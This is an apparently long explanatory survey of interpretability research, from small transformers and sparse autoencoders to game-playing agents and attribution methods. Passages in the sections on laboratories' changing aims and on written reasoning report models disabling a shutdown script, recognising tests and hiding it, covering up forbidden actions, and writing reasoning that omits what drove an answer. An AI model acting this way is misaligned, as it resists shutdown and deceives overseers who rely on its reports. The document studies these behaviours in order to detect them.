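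Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They used attention, the step in a transformer that sets how much weight each input gets. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its weight by about 3.4, and the networks then copied the numbers to their output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 7, 12, 40 and 41, about 77% of the weight goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so a network picks 41.

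Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof. Three of them show the pattern:

| What the proof checks | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| All 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Only the largest number, the last number and one other | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Still less, using more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

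The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that the explanation is largely right, because a wrong one would not allow such a shortcut. The third proof loses much more, because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the most harm possible. If ten unexplained parts each shift the result by 1 up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 3, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained effects "structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. In a deep network, they could build up until the proof guaranteed nothing.

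*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, however researchers found the explanation. By this standard, "it gives more weight to larger numbers and copies them" is a good but incomplete explanation of these networks.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It may have more than a million neurons. An obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly. If they are all in French, it is easy to guess that the neuron detects French.

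A neuron often responds to texts or images that seem to have nothing in common, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions image neurons that respond to "poetry" and "dice". The same article reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's output.

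In this field, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as being written in legal language. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so some neurons have to help represent several features.

Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if the network gives each feature its own pair of outputs, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120° apart. To detect A, a later neuron multiplies the two outputs by A's own pair of numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1. Later neurons that detect B and C in the same way get −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. Three features therefore fit into two neurons, but anyone who looks only at the first neuron will see it react to all three. If all three features are present at once, the outputs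 cancel to zero and the information is lost. This method works only for features that rarely occur together, which may be true of most features in ordinary text.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, researchers first have to separate the features. To do this, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the outputs x of a group of neurons as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed starting point, each d is the direction of one feature and each f is that feature's current strength. There are many more features than neurons, but the training penalises large totals of f, so nearly all strengths are zero for any one token.

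In 2023, researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way. Some features stood for DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A human judge, who did not know which was which, rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

But the sum is only an approximation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when researchers replace the activity at one layer of a language model with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The activity that the autoencoder misses therefore clearly affects the model's predictions. To follow a computation through the model, researchers would need autoencoders at several layers, and the errors could add up.

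The features have also been less useful than researchers hoped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Results were similarly poor when the team tried to make models unlearn things. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page by the Stanford researcher Chris Potts, reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods on AxBench, a test of how well a method can detect and control concepts inside a language model. The DeepMind team still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

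### The dispute of 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped discover neurons similar to the cat-and-car neuron at OpenAI, argued that the field had gone in the wrong direction. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons make sense as they are and that researchers can study them directly.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the car feature stored in the dog neurons until a later layer used it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. It responds to a V shape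 that cat faces and car fronts share.

Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural changes that engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, although the network's size and training data were the same. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should instead respond to more unrelated things.

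For language models, the essay gives a rough estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the odd cases developed gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

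The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its score depends on whether one includes weak responses and whether these topics count as related. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against taking the number too precisely.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reported better measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' outputs to zero for each token raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most of what these neurons contribute therefore comes from a few strong outputs.

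They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested and checked the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given only the description, could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the description to simulate the neuron's strong responses token by token, and replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

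The first of these tests is fairly easy. Random texts rarely mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in America" would help pick out the texts that activate a Colorado neuron. The simulation test is more demanding, and a sizeable share of the damage remained in that test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Goodfire sells products based on interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Outside confirmation therefore matters more than usual, and there is some. Months earlier, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons give descriptions as sparse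 as those from sparse autoencoders, and had used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

### What the critics dispute

Other researchers were less impressed by the essay, and *Media Monitor* relays three objections from *MIT Technology Review*. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the big picture. All three commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which answer part of Potts's objection.

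Hilton's 0.01% is presumably a rough judgement, but it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. Hilton's figure is for how much of a model's processing researchers understand, while Cammarata's is for the share of neurons with a role that someone can name. Knowing the roles of individual neurons doesn't explain how they produce an output together. Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

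How many neurons would such an explanation have to include? A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model and tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

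| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models are sparser in relative terms, but a full account of one prediction is longer. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect descriptions, nobody could read them all to find out why a model chose one word. A usable explanation has to pick out the few neurons that matter for a particular question or group many neurons under a simpler description.

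The group also counted the neurons in Goodfire's model again. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts that the router chose, but had not pruned a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. It would have needed only 12% if the pruning had ranked all of them together. That is still fairly sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The group has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model. It plans to test the 90% estimate but has not done so yet.

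Another worry is that descriptions of neurons that work on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, or on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on such material, noting that one purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen before. As with any scientific hypothesis, a description's success on familiar cases is weak evidence that it will hold on unfamiliar ones.

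### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can train a network to be easier to understand instead of trying to untangle it after training. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. A zero weight means no connection, so a reader has far fewer paths to follow.

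To measure the benefit, the OpenAI researchers pruned each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. This second test matters because the full model might not rely on a circuit, even if that circuit can do the task on its own.

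*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Most of the weights are zero and need no explanation, so in some sense most of the model's parameters are accounted for. But the non-zero weights perform all of the computation, and knowing what each one does is not enough to explain how they work together.

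These models come closer to interpretability by construction than any other language models described here, though finding their circuits still takes pruning and experiments. They are also less capable than ordinary language models, and the results so far concern simple tasks. For existing models, the OpenAI researchers propose "bridges". They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, together with linear maps that translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. A finding about the sparse model could then help explain the ordinary one, if the translation is accurate.

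### Two laboratories change their aims

Researchers did much of this work in the hope of explaining whole networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, concluded that the methods needed conceptual and practical improvements. Two of the leading teams have since given up complete explanation as their main goal.

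Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose first author, Nanda, had led the work on modular addition. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding. It also thought that very powerful AI might arrive soon, which favoured research with earlier benefits. The team had also learned from its work on sparse autoencoders, having spent months improving their scores for reconstruction and sparsity without finding out whether the autoencoders were useful. It now tests its methods on concrete tasks, starting with the simplest methods.

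One of its examples comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour and unexpectedly measured a rate of 0%, because the model had got better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important about the model without knowing how most of it worked.

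In another case, the DeepMind team did not need to look inside the model. While solving mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When the team made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

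The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. One reader of the announcement objected that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, without any plan for using them. Research on networks that do modular addition (adding numbers on a clock) supports this to some extent, since nobody needed such a network.

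Anthropic's interpretability team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

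*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of internal values into a description in plain English, and the second tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it.

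The descriptions are much easier to read than a circuit diagram, but training does not directly reward them for being true. A description can contain enough correct detail for a good reconstruction and still be wrong about the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

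## What is different about explaining a policy learned by reinforcement?

A policy is also a function from inputs to outputs, so the methods and limits described so far apply to it as well. But its outputs are actions that change what happens next, whereas a network that labels tumours has no influence on which scan it gets next.

Suppose the delivery robot has 60% charge and a customer 2 km away, but it goes to recharge. This trip doesn't require it to. Perhaps requests for long trips usually come in around noon, and the robot completes more deliveries over the day if it charges beforehand. A list of the inputs that influenced the decision would include the time of day but not the expected noon trips, which are the reason the robot recharges.

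The reason for a robot's action can also lie in its training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.90 of its value, but with a factor of 0.9 it counts for only 0.35. Two robots trained with these settings could act differently in the same street, and the discount factor that caused the difference would not appear in either finished network. A robot may also avoid a bridge only because the simulator it learned in often blocked that bridge.

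A policy also helps determine which situations the agent meets. A robot that always recharges at 40% battery never gets down to 15%, so its logs don't show what it would do there. If engineers adjust the policy, the robot may reach situations that an explanation based on those logs didn't cover.

### One action, overall behaviour and aims

Saulières sorts the research by whether methods try to explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the whole policy. There is no separate category for explaining the agent's goals, although people often want to know them.

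In the survey, 54 papers explain a single action by scoring the features of the situation, often with saliency maps, and 31 by describing what the agent could expect to happen next. A few construct a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. This can fail, as when one method was used to generate a Ms. Pac-Man screen on which the agent would go left instead of right, and the resulting screen left out the Ms. Pac-Man character.

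Explanations of overall behaviour include readable policies, simpler copies of a policy, and summaries of an agent's most important moments. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) takes another approach for agents that must balance two goals, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but save energy. It cuts recordings of the agent into short pieces, groups similar pieces, and trains new agents on the recordings with one group left out at a time. If a robot trained without the long leaps is slower but uses less energy, the leaps helped the original robot run faster. This shows what a behaviour contributes to the results, but it reveals little about the computation inside the original network.

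Reward decomposition comes closest to explaining what an agent pursues. The designers split the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate estimate of the expected return for each type. For the delivery robot, the estimates in some situation might be:

| Action | Deliveries | Flat battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Recharge | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.65 |

The robot recharges because recharging loses 0.20 in deliveries but gains 0.25 by making a flat battery less likely. This clearly explains the choice in terms of the designers' reward. But an agent may have learned to pursue something else that always accompanied the reward during training, and the table would look the same.

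For most of these methods, there is also little evidence that they help anyone. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly within the field, only 55 tested their method with users.

### CoinRun: editing what an agent can see

Jacob Hilton and Nick Cammarata, who disagreed in 2026 about how well researchers understand neural networks, had earlier studied a game-playing agent together. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), they and their colleagues trained a network on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each possible action and a value, which is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level, since the coin is the only reward.

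The researchers took the third of the network's five convolutional layers and grouped its activity into a few features. Some responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects, and the researchers calculated how much each one raised or lowered the value. This helped explain particular mistakes. In one level, an enemy briefly blocked the view of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far to the right and hit the buzzsaw. In another, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

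To test their account, they changed weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels that the agent failed because of each obstacle:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
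| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits did roughly what the researchers intended. Failures from enemies moving right also rose in the third row, perhaps because enemies can change direction. But the blindness was only partial. Making buzzsaws completely invisible caused two and a half times as many failures as the edit did (last row), so the network must have other ways of detecting them that the researchers hadn't found.

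They also had little success with other layers. The later ones seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher, so the study explains much of what the agent sees but not how it uses this to time a jump.

Hilton and colleagues could explain more features in agents trained on more levels. Two researchers judged about 20% of the features interpretable on average in agents trained on only 100 levels, compared with about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels had largely memorised them and finished only about 63% of new ones. Hilton and colleagues suggest that features become interpretable when training is varied enough to require general features, but they call this hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

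The study also left open whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. In training the coin was always at the end, so the reward could not distinguish between these goals. Neither could a list of the features that raised the value in ordinary levels, even though the coin feature was one of them. The difference showed only when other researchers later changed the environment by moving the coin elsewhere, and agents trained on CoinRun tended to run past it to the end.

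### Sokoban: reading and changing a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no built-in model for predicting what a move would do. It still behaved as if it planned ahead. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

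That could have been the effect of complicated habits. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from those numbers which direction the agent would next step onto the square from, if at all, and which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board.

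The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first attempt was blocked. The agent's plans became more accurate when it had to wait for five steps.

A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the memory so that it represented "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. In brackets are the results for random changes of similar size:

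| Altered plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The route of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

In most cases the random changes also worked about 30% of the time, with large variation between trials, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to keep the agent from taking the short route. The gap between the two kinds of change is still wide, especially in the third layer. This is much better evidence than the probes alone that the plans guide the agent's actions.

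Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how another DRC network makes its plans, which they could read without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave it in a certain direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They could also make the agent take a different action about 88% of the time by changing the channels for single directions.

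Suppose a box has to move three squares right to reach its target. The network first marks "right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. Small sets of weights then copy each mark to a neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the marks meet. These weights encode the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square further right. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes remain, the marks for different directions suppress each other on the box's square until the stronger one dominates.

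Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. Its longer plans tended to fade, so they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They also found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

A "model-free" agent can therefore learn part of a model, and the "model-based" MuZero can work without an accurate one. The labels describe how engineers built and trained an agent, and are a poor guide to what it has learned.

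In the Sokoban studies, the agent behaves as if it cared about the length of a route, but it actually takes the route whose two ends meet first, which is normally the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the channels that the network gives longer routes a lower score, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training. They got the agent to take the longer of two routes by exploiting the way it selects them.

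This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained agent so far, but it has gaps. The researchers could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do, and the 10.5% loss shows that the channels outside the plan have some effect. The network is also small, and its environment is a grid, which makes it easy to match its memory to the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another kind of network, but they consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

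### AlphaZero: old concepts and new ones

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search program uses these to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether the network had still learned concepts that human players use.

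"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used more than a hundred concepts that a program can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. Some came from Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluation function was written by people. The study trained linear probes to predict each concept from the network's activations, using up to 100,000 positions, at every layer and at many points in the network's training. Many concepts were easier to predict from the trained network than from the board or from an untrained network. Most of these appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

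One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of its worst errors, the prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 positions White could take Black's queen. The network's internal values may therefore already have taken the capture into account.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's result from human concepts. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. This progression may resemble how human beginners learn.

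These results show that the network contains information about the concepts. Unlike the Sokoban researchers, however, McGrath and colleagues did not change that information to see whether the moves changed. They also left out the search, which can select a different move from the one the network ranks first. Their study therefore doesn't explain why AlphaZero played a particular move. Since they looked only for concepts from a list, they could not have found one that no player had thought of.

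Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines from the same search, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal values that was stronger throughout the preferred line. They assumed this pattern was related to the choice.

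Many patterns found in this way will be familiar or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that showed a pattern, and kept the pattern only if the training helped that version with new positions of the same kind. They then dropped any pattern that the network's values for human games could account for as well as its values for AlphaZero's own games. According to a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 out of a thousand.

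In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. But four players are a small group, and practice alone might have helped. The test with the weaker network had a better control, because the researchers also trained that network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those.

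The result is relevant to the worry that networks may use concepts that people lack. People seem to have learned such concepts from examples, without being given a definition. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the queen example only roughly, as manoeuvres across the whole board, and warn that labels oversimplify. A grandmaster who has learned the concept can play better without being able to say why AlphaZero moved its queen.

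### Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as its state and the next token as its action. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement to solve problems, for instance by rewarding correct final answers, and these models often write pages of reasoning before answering.

Studying what reinforcement learning changes inside a model has so far explained little about the model's answers. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after such training. They estimated how much each connection between the parts of a model mattered while it solved mathematics problems. After training, the connections usually mattered more on average, and their importance was spread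 more evenly. But for one model, DeepSeek-Math, the average rose on one set of problems and fell slightly on another in three of four settings. A model trained on comparisons between answers showed no consistent change. These averages don't reveal a model's goal or how it reached an answer.

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether a model's written reasoning describes how it found them, so the reasoning can seem to explain an answer in plain language without doing so accurately. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a stray note that the answer is C. A model might choose C because of the note and write a derivation that never mentions it. If C is correct, the model gets the full reward.

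The text can still be part of the computation. A model processes its earlier reasoning as it produces each new token, so a written intermediate result can work like the Sokoban agent's memory. Researchers can test this similarly, by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the text may be incomplete, because the model also does a lot of computation within its layers for every token.

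Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning helped researchers find out why it had disabled a shutdown script, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without writing anything about it.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such a model's written reasoning may be accurate and still omit the step that decided the outcome.

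## What can saliency maps and other feature scores show?

Unlike language models, networks that label images, assess loans or play games don't write out their reasoning. The most common explanation of a single output from these networks is a list of scores, one for each part of the input. A saliency map shows the scores as colours over an image. Popular scoring methods measure different things, so whether a bright patch over a tumour shows that the network used the right part of the scan depends on the method.

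### Gradients and baselines

The simplest score is the gradient of the output F with respect to each input, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output changes as that input changes. For the delivery robot's single neuron, the gradient equals the weights, 0.05 per percentage point of battery and −0.4 per kilometre of distance. Because the units differ, these numbers don't show that distance matters eight times as much as battery.

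A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. The robot's two-neuron controller computes 3 − 0.1 × shortfall − excess, where the shortfall is how far the charge is below 60%, in percentage points, and the excess is how far the trip is over 2 km, in kilometres. With 70% charge and a 1 km trip, both are zero and stay zero after any small change. The gradients for charge and distance are therefore zero, even though the robot would go to recharge if its battery were nearly empty.

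Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the thing to be explained. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

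IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline for the two-neuron controller is 50% charge and 3 km, the battery gradient on the way to 70% and 1 km is 0.1 until the charge passes 60%, halfway along, and zero after that. Its average is therefore 0.05. The charge rises by 20 points, so the battery's score is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The distance also gets a score of 1. The two scores add up to 2, which is the difference between the controller's output for the actual input (3) and for the baseline (1). Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness, for ordinary networks.

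The choice of baseline can change the scores completely. For the single neuron the gradient is the same everywhere, so each score is the weight times the change from the baseline. Here are the scores for one decision, to drive on with 60% charge and 4 km to go:

| Baseline | Battery score | Distance score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5 km | 10 × 0.05 = +0.5 | −1 × −0.4 = +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 100%, 0 km | −40 × 0.05 = −2 | 4 × −0.4 = −1.6 | −3.6 |

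Both rows are correct. The top row's scores explain why the neuron's output is higher than for a longer trip on less charge, and the bottom row's explain why it is lower than for no trip on a full battery. But someone who sees only "battery: −2" could easily and wrongly think that more charge would have made the robot less likely to drive on. Dividing each battery score by the battery's change from the baseline gives the correct weight of 0.05 in both rows, but this works only because the neuron is linear.

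For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline, since most networks' output for it is near zero. The formula then gives every black pixel a score of zero, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. If a network recognises tumours by dark patches, the map will omit the darkest pixels, however much the decision depends on them.

### Shapley values

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Researchers now use it to divide a network's output among its inputs. Let φ(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S keep their actual values and all the others vary. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

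Svᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. In other words, one reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far the expected output moves when input i is revealed. Shapley values are also complete. They add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.

An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and there are far too many orders in which to add them, so tools such as the popular SHAP only estimate Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations for integrated gradients. The two methods can also disagree. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because the first number is the smaller one all along the path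 from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise a more serious objection with a function of four yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a robot's warning lamp lights only if the robot is outdoors and exactly one of its three sensors has failed. (If more than one fails, the robot shuts down.) The robot is outdoors, all three sensors work, and the lamp is off. The three working sensors guarantee that the lamp is off, whether the robot is outdoors or indoors. Being outdoors is therefore not part of any minimal sufficient reason for the decision, and in that sense it is irrelevant. Yet it gets the largest Shapley value, 0.1719, while each working sensor gets −0.1198.

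The table shows how 0.1719 is calculated. The lamp counts as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and all combinations are equally likely.

| Facts already revealed | Average output | Average after revealing "outdoors" | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One sensor works (3 cases) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
| Two sensors work (3 cases) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
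| All three sensors work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Once we know all the sensors work, the location makes no difference. The whole score comes from the other rows, which include imaginary robots with failed sensors.

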